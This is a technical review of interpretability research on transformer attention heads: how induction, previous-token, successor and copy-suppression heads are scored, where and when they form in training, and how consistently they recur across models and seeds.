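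Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a second mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. In the example, it would receive "position 1" and attend to position 2, without needing information from a previous-token head. This mechanism needs position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but many other models do not. Two induction heads can therefore have the same function but different relations to other heads, and Trott's list of five tests treats function and relations separately.

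### Scoring a head

For a text of $n$ tokens, the previous-token score of a head is its average attention to the preceding position:

$$P = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{d=2}^{n} A_{d,\,d-1}$$

Here $A_{d,s}$ is again the attention weight from position $d$ to position $s$, so a score of 0.6 means that on average 60% of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

The prefix-matching score measures the attention pattern of an induction head. Researchers feed the model $m$ random tokens and then the same tokens again. In the version used by Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the score is

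$$M = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} A_{m+i,\,i+1}$$

Position $m+i$ holds the second copy of token $i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. Four random tokens give three attention weights to average, so weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over 100 positions would score 0.01. The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head might attend to the right place for some other reason, such as recognising a common phrase.

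The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, not what it writes. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, since some heads have the same attention pattern but lower that logit (anti-induction heads). Heads that pass both tests can still behave differently on ordinary text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head with a score of 0.85 also matched words across translations. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one.

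Induction heads are a small minority in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) scored all 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B on prefix matching. About 3%, or roughly 30 heads, scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. These heads were spread over various layers. Crosbie and Shutova used the score as a proxy for induction behavior and did not trace the circuit behind each head.

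They also tested whether the model relies on these heads. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to classify four-letter strings by whether they repeated a pair, as in "XHXH", after seeing ten labelled examples. Its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the outputs of the top 1% of heads with their averages reduced accuracy to 59.7%, compared with 85.9% for random heads from the same layers. Blocking only those heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens reduced it to 65.3%, so most of the drop came from losing the induction pattern.

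### An abrupt start in training

Olsson and colleagues conducted the first broad survey of induction heads, covering 34 models with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. They found induction heads in every model with at least two layers. The heads appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. At the same time, the loss curve had a visible bump and the models became much better at using context. The gap between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

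The relative depth of induction heads varied with model size. In small attention-only models they were in the last layer, and in five- and six-layer models with MLPs they were more often in the second-to-last. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the network. Their relative depth in a small model is therefore a poor guide to where to look for them in a large one.

This survey is good evidence that the type recurs across sizes, but it provides little evidence about seeds, because Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. The models trained on a given dataset also saw the same text in the same order, which could have made their timing more similar, though a second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same change. Olsson and colleagues could not date the change precisely in the larger models because they had only 14 or 15 snapshots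 from each training run.

### The same time, different places

Trott studied previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models, covering nine random seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). He calculated every head's previous-token score on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, at 16 training checkpoints, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

In all four model sizes, the highest score rose sharply at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single smooth curve to all the runs, predicting the score from only the logarithm of the training step. The curve accounted for 95% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$) and placed the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000. The scores of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply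 and reached higher peaks.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. There was some sign of a peak in the middle layers across sizes, and later layers attended less to the previous token on average, but neither pattern would reliably locate the head in a new run. When Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current token, the results for position also changed, but the results for timing did not.

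The agreement in timing is real but less exact than the correlations suggest. Any two curves that stay low, jump at around the same step and then stay high will correlate strongly. No checkpoints exist between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 550 and 950 would both first appear at step 1,000. Trott also followed only the strongest head, so he could not distinguish a model with one previous-token head from a model with five. He measured only attention, not whether the heads contribute to predictions in the same way.

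The Pythia models also share the training settings that affect timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences per training update, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. They found that the number of training tokens before induction heads start to form is about

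$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. When the batch size doubles, the heads form after about 55% more tokens but about 23% fewer updates, because each update covers twice as many tokens. In six settings repeated with three seeds each, the timing varied little between seeds. Two seeds of one Pythia model therefore form these heads at similar times partly because they have the same batch size and context size. Models with other settings could form the same heads at very different times.

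Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on the onset of induction heads, whereas Trott found that previous-token heads appeared earlier in larger models. These results may not conflict, since they concern different heads and Trott's differences were subtle. But onsets are hard to compare between studies. For Pythia's settings, the formula puts the start of induction heads at about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390, which is before Trott's date for the previous-token heads they normally depend on. This discrepancy may only reflect how each study defined the onset, because Aoyama and colleagues marked the beginning of the rise, and each early Pythia checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the previous one.

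The order in which the heads form is clearer in very small models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied four seeds of an attention-only model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. Previous-token heads began to form in a stage of training that ended at around step 9,000, and induction heads began to form in the next stage, which ended at around step 17,500. The heads in each finished model are listed below as layer:head, with both numbers counted from zero.

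| Seed | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every seed has both types, but the number of heads varies. The order of heads in a layer is arbitrary, so a match such as 1:6 in seeds 1 and 3 is meaningless. The agreement in layers is also uninformative, because a two-layer model can only build this circuit with the previous-token head in the first layer and the induction head in the second. Wang and colleagues also slightly perturbed each head's weights and measured how this affected the predictions of different kinds of token. The overall organisation was very similar in all four seeds, although different heads filled the same role in different seeds.

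Head numbers can be compared across runs that begin with the same weights, as in an experiment by Fittschen and colleagues. They trained one randomly initialised transformer body three times, changing the embeddings, the order of the data and the tokeniser. About four of the 144 heads in each run became induction heads, and no two runs shared any. With so few induction heads per run, an overlap would be unlikely by chance. The heads' initial weights evidently did not determine which ones became induction heads.

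They got a very different result when the body had already been trained on other English text. They replaced its embeddings and output matrix and trained it three more times. Three induction heads were in the same places in every run, and all three had formed in the first round of training. Further training tends to keep an existing induction circuit where it is, so two models fine-tuned from the same parent should share their induction heads, even though two models trained from scratch share only the type.

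Fittschen and colleagues also built an induction circuit by hand in a randomly initialized model, using a few statistics measured on the trained model but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words, models with the hand-built circuit had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for models that started from the trained body and 88.4 for those that started from random weights. At that stage, a new circuit of the right type was as useful as the whole trained body, including its original heads.

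### Training without a reward for copying

Induction heads appear very regularly in transformers with two or more layers. To test whether such models must form them, Şahin and colleagues changed which tokens count towards the training loss. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if the pair it forms with the preceding token has already appeared in the context. In "Ada Lovelace met Ada Lovelace", the second "Lovelace" doesn't count because "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, but the second "Ada" does count because "met Ada" is new.

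The models have 1 billion parameters, use the Pythia design, and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. HAPAX excluded 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. The table shows how many of the 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%.

| Run | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Main seed | 12 | 1 |
| Second seed | 8 | 1 |
| Third seed | 9 | 2 |

The one strong head in the main HAPAX run also developed gradually, over 1,800 steps, rather than in the usual sudden jump. The runs with the second and third seeds used different hardware and a different number format from the main run, which makes the agreement between seeds somewhat more convincing.

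Excluding a third of the tokens could have weakened the model by giving it less to learn from. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model that excluded the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, this model could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The choice of tokens mattered much more than their number.

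HAPAX not only removes the reward for copying but also penalizes it. Whenever a counted token follows one that has appeared before, the correct answer is by construction different from every earlier continuation, so a model that copies one will be wrong. Heads that find an earlier continuation can still be useful if the model then rules it out, which may explain what happened to the heads that kept some prefix-matching. Among the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

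Aoyama and colleagues tested what happens when copying is less useful but not penalized. They kept the batch and context size fixed and selected training text to vary the share of passages containing repeated pairs of tokens. With more repetition, induction heads became stronger but did not form significantly earlier or later. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, none formed. None formed on ordinary text with a context of 16 tokens or fewer either, presumably because such short passages contain little repetition. But Tom Lieberum reported in a comment on the work of Olsson and colleagues that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context of only 4 tokens. So a short context doesn't itself prevent the heads from forming if the data make them useful enough.

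Induction heads are surprisingly hard to remove without changing the reward. Şahin and colleagues first penalized prefix-matching attention on random sequences only, but the models still used the pattern on ordinary text. Applying the penalty to ordinary text lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the models kept copying by attending one position away from the usual one. The researchers also tried resetting any head to random weights once its score passed 0.3, which led a model with 160 million parameters to form about three times as many induction heads as it would have otherwise.

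Given these experiments, the best explanation for why induction heads recur is that training data contains repetition and the loss rewards predicting it. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, and a transformer can predict these repeats with a simple circuit that works for any token. Training rewards copying in every seed, but this reward doesn't favour a particular head, and several layers may work equally well. Every run would therefore develop the same type of head, without close matches between individual heads. The explanation also implies that induction heads could be rare in models with the same architecture trained on data with little repetition.

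Previous-token heads also recur because models use them to join the pieces of words split into several tokens. They may also encourage some prefix-matching on their own. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the five strongest at the end of training. Starting weights may therefore give some heads a slight advantage, but in Fittschen and colleagues' runs any such advantage was too weak to persist when the embeddings, tokeniser and data order changed.

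Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, which would be a further reason to expect them in every capable model. The HAPAX models count against a strong version of this, because they evidently learned to follow examples without first forming a strong set of induction heads. On 34 tasks that copying can't properly solve, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries, they averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for ordinary training. When Şahin and colleagues ensured that the correct answer never appeared among the examples, the HAPAX model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

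## Successor heads

When a successor head attends to an item in an ordered sequence, it raises the logit of the next item, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", "4" after "3" or "April" after "March". Unlike an induction head, which copies a token already in the text, it can predict a token that hasn't appeared. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reported such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. An earlier study, *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* (Gould, Ho and colleagues), found that just two heads are mainly responsible for GPT-2 small's completion of "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", and that the same explanation extends to months and numbers.

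### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

The embedding matrix $W_E$ first turns "Monday" into a vector, and the first MLP layer, numbered 0, transforms it. If a later head attends to "Monday", its OV circuit converts the result into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The unembedding $W_U$ then translates this vector into a change in the logit of every token. Doing the same for the whole vocabulary gives a matrix that Gould and colleagues call the head's effective OV circuit:

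$$M = W_U\,(W_O W_V)\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The entry $M_{y,x}$ is the amount by which the head raises the logit of token $y$ when it attends to token $x$. In a successor head, the column for "Monday" should have a higher value for "Tuesday" than for any other day. Researchers can calculate $M$ from the weights without running the model on any text, and they use the same product to study copy-suppression heads. The calculation assumes the head attends entirely to one token, and it ignores whatever the layers in between add to that token's vector.

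The first MLP layer belongs in the formula because it adds to the embedding before later heads read the residual stream, for instance through the unigram neurons that extend the embedding in GPT-2. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Ameisen and Batson repeated the analysis on an 18-layer model and noticed a sharp change in how it represented numbers, days and months between the embedding and the output of the first MLP layer. When Gould and colleagues scored the first MLP layer without any head, it found the successor less than 1% of the time, which is evidence against the idea that this layer does the incrementing and the head only passes on the result.

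### The successor score

The test set has eight tasks, each an ordered list of single tokens.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerals | "1" to "2" |
| Number words | "one" to "two" |
| Ordinal words | "first" to "second" |
| Days | "Monday" to "Tuesday" |
| Abbreviated days | "Mon" to "Tue" |
| Months | "January" to "February" |
| Abbreviated months | "Jan" to "Feb" |
| Letters | "A" to "B" |

Only days and months wrap round, so "Sunday" leads to "Monday" but "Z" leads nowhere. If $T$ is the set of test tokens and $s(x)$ is the true successor of $x$, the successor score of a head is

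$$S = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\,M_{s(x),x} > M_{y,x} \ \text{for every other } y \text{ in the task of } x\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A head is a successor head if $S$ is above one half, meaning that the true successor outranks the other tokens of its own task for more than half of the test tokens.

A head is very unlikely to pass by chance. If its outputs were random, it would rank the true successor first for about one day in 7, one month in 12 and one letter in 26. A head that mapped every token to itself would score zero, because the input token is one of the candidates and would rank above the successor.

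But the test doesn't penalise a head for raising a token outside the task more than the correct successor. Suppose attending to "Monday" raises "Tuesday" by 3.0, "Wednesday" by 2.1 and "two" by 3.4. The head still gets credit for "Monday", even though it raises "two" more than "Tuesday". The same would be true if it raised a word unrelated to lists the most. And since the score pools all the tokens, a head can do badly on days and still qualify by doing well on longer lists.

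Anthropic used a stricter comparison, which ranked the successor against the tokens of every list in its test set, which also included Roman numerals. The best head still put the right successor first for about 80% of tokens, and the second-best head did so for about 60%. The second-best head's mistakes were mostly within related categories, such as numerals and number words. Some of these would not count as mistakes under the original rule, so the head would probably score higher under that rule.

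In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) wrote their own version of the score because the original code was not public. They also compared each successor with every other answer in their data. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) compared the right answer with the whole vocabulary, but their test was much less demanding of the head in other ways. They also left out the first MLP layer.

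| Test | What the right answer must do | How often, for the head to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Gould and colleagues | Outrank the other tokens of its own task | More than 50% of tokens |
| Anthropic | Outrank the tokens of all the lists | No cutoff |
| Tigges and colleagues | Outrank every other answer in the test set | No cutoff for successor heads |
| Elhelo and Geva | Be in the top 10 of the whole vocabulary (top 25 for Llama-3.1) | At least 15% of pairs |

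These scores don't show whether a model uses the head. A head might have a perfect effective OV circuit but never attend to days or numbers, or its output might be too small to matter. Anthropic therefore ran the model on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, and measured how much the logit of the correct next item dropped. The three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth by this measure. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5, well before the three successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13, and may supply information to them. A faster, approximate estimate of each head's contribution gave the same top head, but the rest of its ranking matched poorly. Anthropic presented this work as preliminary, but it is a useful replication by a separate team on a different model.

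One of the relations Elhelo and Geva tested maps a year to the following year. In one model, setting the outputs of the heads with the highest scores for this relation to zero reduced accuracy from 0.92 to 0.00, compared with 0.87 after removing random heads. Accuracy on unrelated tasks fell only from 0.83 to 0.79. The effect is highly specific, but they removed up to 150 or 250 heads at a time, depending on the model, so the result gives little evidence about whether a single head is responsible for most of it.

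### Which models have one

Gould and colleagues looked for the highest-scoring head in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, this is head 0 in layer 12, which scores eight times as high as the next head. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the next head must score below 13%. Succession in that model is therefore concentrated in one head, at least as measured by the weights. It is less concentrated in Anthropic's model, where heads score 80% and 60%.

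GPT-2 large is an exception, as none of its heads passes the cutoff. It shares its basic design and training data with the other GPT-2 models, so a successor head in one member of a family doesn't guarantee one in another. The 50% cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since a head that scored 45% would be much more like a successor head than like a typical head. One can conclude only that successor heads are common and occur across model families and a nearly four-hundredfold range of sizes.

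Gould and colleagues call this evidence for a weak form of universality. "Weak" is the right word because they compared the best head in each of several models and did not compare seeds, so the evidence is about this type of head rather than individual heads.

Tigges and colleagues give a reason to doubt that individual successor heads would match well. They followed the heads through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scoring those that belonged to the circuits for particular tasks. One task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Successor heads appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes, at about the same time as induction heads. In Pythia-160M, the main successor head was initially head 9 in layer 5, but it lost the behaviour towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 began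 to show more of it.

The main successor head can move six layers within a single training run. A researcher who compared head 9 in layer 5 at two late checkpoints might conclude that the model had lost its successor head, when a different head had taken over. The position of the main successor head could differ at least as much between two separate runs. Total successor behaviour in the circuits also declined later in training, although the models did not get worse at the tasks. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads might be performing this function, each with a larger effect on the logits.

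### A shared representation of number

It is odd that one head can increment both "March" and "3", since the tokens look nothing alike. A head could in principle store a separate rule for each of the hundreds of pairs. Gould and colleagues proposed instead that the model represents such a token as the sum of two vectors, one for its index (its place in the list) and one for its domain (which list it belongs to):

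$$h(\text{March}) \approx v_3 + d_{\text{month}}, \qquad h(\text{3}) \approx v_3 + d_{\text{numeral}}$$

Here $h$ is the representation after the first MLP layer. The head would then need only one rule, which replaces $v_3$ with $v_4$ and keeps the domain.

To test this, they trained linear maps that split each representation into an index part and a domain part. If the split is right, adding the index part of "March" to the domain part of "Monday" should give something that works like "Wednesday", the third day, and a successor head should turn it into "Thursday". Decoding successors this way was 0.90 accurate on the eight tasks used to build the split, but it transferred poorly to Roman numerals, where accuracy was only 0.125. Roman numerals are an awkward case because "I" is usually a pronoun, and "V" and "X" are also letters of the alphabet, with quite different places in that list.

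Ameisen and Batson at Anthropic found a similar division with a different method. They took the part of every head's effective OV circuit that covers ordinal tokens and applied independent component analysis, which looks for a few patterns whose weighted sums reproduce all the heads. One pattern mapped tokens to their successors but only partly distinguished between lists, so that "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Others represented a whole category, such as English numbers of any kind. The heads with the highest successor scores also had the largest weights on the succession pattern. This is what one would expect if the index and the domain are separate vectors that a head can process separately. It would also explain why the second-best head so often picked a token from a neighbouring list.

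The index vectors have a structure based on the last digit. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each representation from a few of many learned directions, and found what they call mod-10 features. Each feature is active on tokens whose indices have the same remainder when divided by 10. The feature for 2, for example, is active on "2", "12", "32", "two" and "February".

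Two other methods confirmed the mod-10 features found with a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe trained to read the last digit of numerals also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 non-numeric tokens, where guessing would get about ten. Some single neurons in the first MLP layer also respond to numbers with a particular last digit. These checks matter because a sparse autoencoder can produce directions that reflect its own training more than the model's. Mod-10 features appeared in models of different architectures and sizes, so the representation that successor heads read seems to recur along with the heads.

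Vector arithmetic is a more demanding test because it tests whether the head uses these features, not just whether they are present. If the head relies on them, subtracting the feature for 3 from the representation of "March" and adding the feature for 7 should make it behave as if it had attended to "July" and predict "August". Such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numerals from 20 to 29, but failed for days and letters.

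Many of the failures reflect what Gould and colleagues call a greater-than bias, the head's tendency to favour tokens that come after the input over those that come before it. An edit that should turn "27" into "22" has to overcome this bias because the right answer, "23", comes before 27. Anthropic saw the same bias in its model, where the successor heads almost always suppressed earlier tokens of the same list. If edits to later months always worked and edits to earlier ones never did, about half would succeed, so the bias alone could account for much of the result for months. The bias less easily explains why the method failed for days and letters. Heads that increment those lists must rely at least partly on something other than the mod-10 features.

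He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that last digits play a similar role in arithmetic. For each attention layer, they trained a replacement made of thousands of small units, each writing in a single direction, with only a few active at a time. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. These units help add numbers and are not successor heads, but they suggest that a newer model also represents numbers partly by their last digit.

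### What the heads do on ordinary text

In a list such as "1. Milk 2. Eggs", a successor head can attend back to the "2" and help predict the "3". Gould and colleagues tested 64 numbered lists, and the head contributed to the next number in all of them. But numbered lists and dates are only a small part of ordinary text. When they examined what a Pythia successor head does there, succession accounted for 38.2% of the loss that the head removed. They identified three other jobs:

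- predicting acronyms, where the head attends to the words that an acronym stands for;
- copying earlier tokens;
- greater-than predictions, such as a later year after an earlier one.

Comparing years may not be a separate function. A head that boosts every later item in an ordered list will help complete "from 1732 to 17" with a later year, even if it has no special mechanism for comparing years. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because the right letter usually has nothing to do with alphabetical order.

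The name "successor head" describes the head's most distinctive behavior, but that behavior may account for well under half of its use. The successor score can't detect the other uses because it is computed only on tokens from ordered lists. Gould and colleagues studied these other uses in only one head, so it remains unclear whether successor heads in other models also predict acronyms or do something else.

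He et al. cite this mixture of tasks as evidence for attention superposition, in which a model's attention layers perform more operations than they have heads. One head then performs several operations, and one operation may be spread over several heads. In Pythia-160M, their method replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 units. One unit in layer 6 attends to an earlier number and predicts the next one, and a separate unit in layer 5 handles acronyms. About a quarter of the units corresponded to more than one of the original heads. If succession and acronyms are separate operations that happen to share a head in one model, each could easily share a head with different operations in another model. Both models would then have a successor head, but the two heads might match poorly overall.

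### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published successor scores for a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Xu (2026) ran the nearest recent test, in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and have about a billion active parameters each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Xu gave the models 118 sequences of five items, such as five consecutive months, and measured how often they predicted the next item.

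In each model, Xu chose as candidates the five heads that, at the last item's position, attended most selectively to that item. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Xu replaced the outputs of various heads with their averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Candidate heads | Random heads in the same layers | Previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 | −21.0 | −28.0 |
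| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 | −57.5 | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 | −21.3 | −57.6 |

The three models do the task about equally well but depend on different heads. Xu takes this as evidence that they use different mechanisms, and suggests that mixture-of-experts models may build such abilities on previous-token heads. OLMoE may still use succession despite its striking dependence on previous-token heads. A model has to detect that it is reading a list before incrementing is useful, and comparing neighbouring items is an obvious way to do that.

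The comparison of candidate heads is weaker. All five candidates in OLMo are in the first layer, where removing any five heads badly damages the model, and the results for random heads varied widely in all three models. More importantly, Xu did not examine what the candidates write. The top candidate in Pythia 1B places 91% of its attention on the previous item and only 7% on the last one, but a successor head should not behave this way in such a sequence. Some of the five may therefore not be successor heads, and real ones may be missing from the list. Calculating the effective OV circuit of every head in OLMo and OLMoE would show whether these models have successor heads, and requires only the published weights.

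## Copy-suppression heads

A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a token that earlier parts of the model predict will come next, if that token has already appeared in the text. This counteracts heads that copy, such as induction heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described the type in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by studying one head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero).

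### Predicting, attending and suppressing

Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

- Earlier parts of the model predict "love", since a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again.
- At "and", L10H7 reads this prediction from the residual stream and attends back to "love".
- The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love".

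Suppose "love" has a logit of 5 before the last step and "war" has 4. Between these two words, "love" has 73% of the probability. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, "war" has 73% instead. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing explain in a blog post that without L10H7, GPT-2 small does continue the phrase with "love". A suppression neuron has a similar effect, but it always lowers the logits of the same set of tokens, whereas this head can lower the logit of almost any token in the text.

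Copy suppression explains two odd findings from earlier research. In GPT-2 small, heads known as negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer in a task about people's names. The anti-induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found do the same when a sequence of random tokens repeats. In both tasks the right answer is already in the text and other heads predict it, so a copy-suppression head would lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models on both tasks and found that the two scores were strongly correlated among heads with positive scores on both. L10H7 scored highest on each task. The correlation leaves out heads that suppress the right answer on only one task, so it doesn't show that every negative head is a copy-suppression head.

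A head that sometimes lowers the right answer helps overall only if it lowers wrong answers more often or more strongly. McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of tokens in ordinary web text where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these, the model was predicting a token that had already appeared in the context, and the head attended to that token and lowered its logit. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the logit of a third "Adobe", which helps the model predict "passwords".

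### Evidence from the weights

To check what the head writes, McDougall and colleagues calculated its effective OV circuit, the same matrix that Gould and colleagues used for successor heads. In a copy-suppression head, the column for "love" should have one of its lowest values at "love" itself, whereas a successor head's column for "Monday" should favour "Tuesday". In L10H7, 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to them, compared with about 0.02% expected for a head with random outputs. The least suppressed tokens are mostly function words such as "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance hardly affects whether they come next.

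The weights are a good predictor of the head's behavior on real text. When L10H7 placed more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The most suppressed token was often closely related to the attended one. For example, when the head attended to "prisons", it mainly suppressed "prison".

A similar matrix describes where the head attends:

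$$N = W_U\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ again stands for the tokens' vectors after the first MLP layer. The entry $N_{y,x}$ is the attention score that an earlier token $x$ receives when the residual stream at the current position predicts $y$. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, predicting a token gives that same token the highest score.

L10H7 could produce this result merely by attending to earlier copies of the current token. GPT-2 uses one matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector that predicts "love" resembles the vector that represents "love" in the input. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ in place of $W_U$, so that the query represented the current token rather than the predicted one. L10H7 matched tokens much less well in this version, while a duplicate-token head, which does attend to earlier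 copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern. L10H7 must therefore respond mainly to what the model predicts.

The match is less exact on real text. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's query to the part that points towards the predicted token, its attention to that token often fell considerably. Something else in the residual stream, which they could not identify, also guides the head.

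### What the 76.9% measures

Both matrices describe what L10H7 would do under idealised conditions. To estimate how much of its effect on ordinary text is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues disabled everything else the head does. Let

$$r_s = A_{ds}\,W_O W_V\,x_s$$

be the vector that the head adds at position $d$ because it attends to the token at position $s$. They made two changes:

- They kept only the part of $r_s$ that lies along the unembedding vector of the token at $s$, and only if it lowers that token's logit.
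- They replaced $r_s$ with its average unless the token at $s$ was among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at $d$. They read off these predictions by applying the unembedding to the residual stream before the head.

In the example, the head can still attend to "love" and lower its logit, but can do almost nothing else. McDougall and colleagues call this a copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). They measured how far it changed the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

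$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi_t \ln\frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $\pi'_t$ is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

Here $\bar{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the average divergence under this ablation, and $\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect on the logits is replaced with its mean. McDougall and colleagues obtained a share of 76.9% for L10H7. For example, the share would be 76.9% if $\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}$ were 0.1 and $\bar{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ were 0.0231.

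Most of the missing 23.1% comes from restricting what the head writes, which alone left 81.1% of the effect. Restricting which tokens the head could respond to left 95.2%. This fits the finding about "prisons" and "prison", because the ablation keeps only the direction of the exact token the head attends to.

The 76.9% is an average over the size of the head's effects, not the share of tokens on which it suppresses copying. The figure also depends on the measure. It is 82% with the average change in loss instead of the KL divergence, but only 45% with the absolute change in loss on each token. Averaging the change in loss lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which matters here because L10H7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it.

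A more serious problem is that versions of the same ablation preserved over 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, most of which are not copy-suppression heads. L10H7 scored higher than all of them, but 50% is evidently easy to reach, so it is a better baseline than zero for judging L10H7's 76.9%.

The ablation also takes the head's attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain when the head attends to a predicted token or how strongly. In a harder test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicted each earlier token. This recovered 25% of the effect, which rose to 61% after they grouped related tokens and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. Much of the remaining error involved capitalised words, which the head suppresses more often than this rule predicts. The evidence that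 L10H7 mainly suppresses copying is strong, but no simple formula can yet replace the head.

### Self-repair in the indirect-object task

Copy suppression also complicates ablation, the standard way to measure how much a component matters. McDougall and colleagues studied this with the indirect-object task, in which a model completes sentences such as "After John and Mary sat down to lunch, Mary passed the salt to". The right answer is "John", and the score is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary".

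Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Near the end of the network, three name-mover heads attend to "John" and copy it, which raises its logit. But "John" is then a predicted token that has already appeared, so L10H7 and a second copy-suppression head, L11H10, attend to it and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. If a researcher removes the name movers, the model predicts "John" less strongly, so the two heads suppress it less. This makes up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

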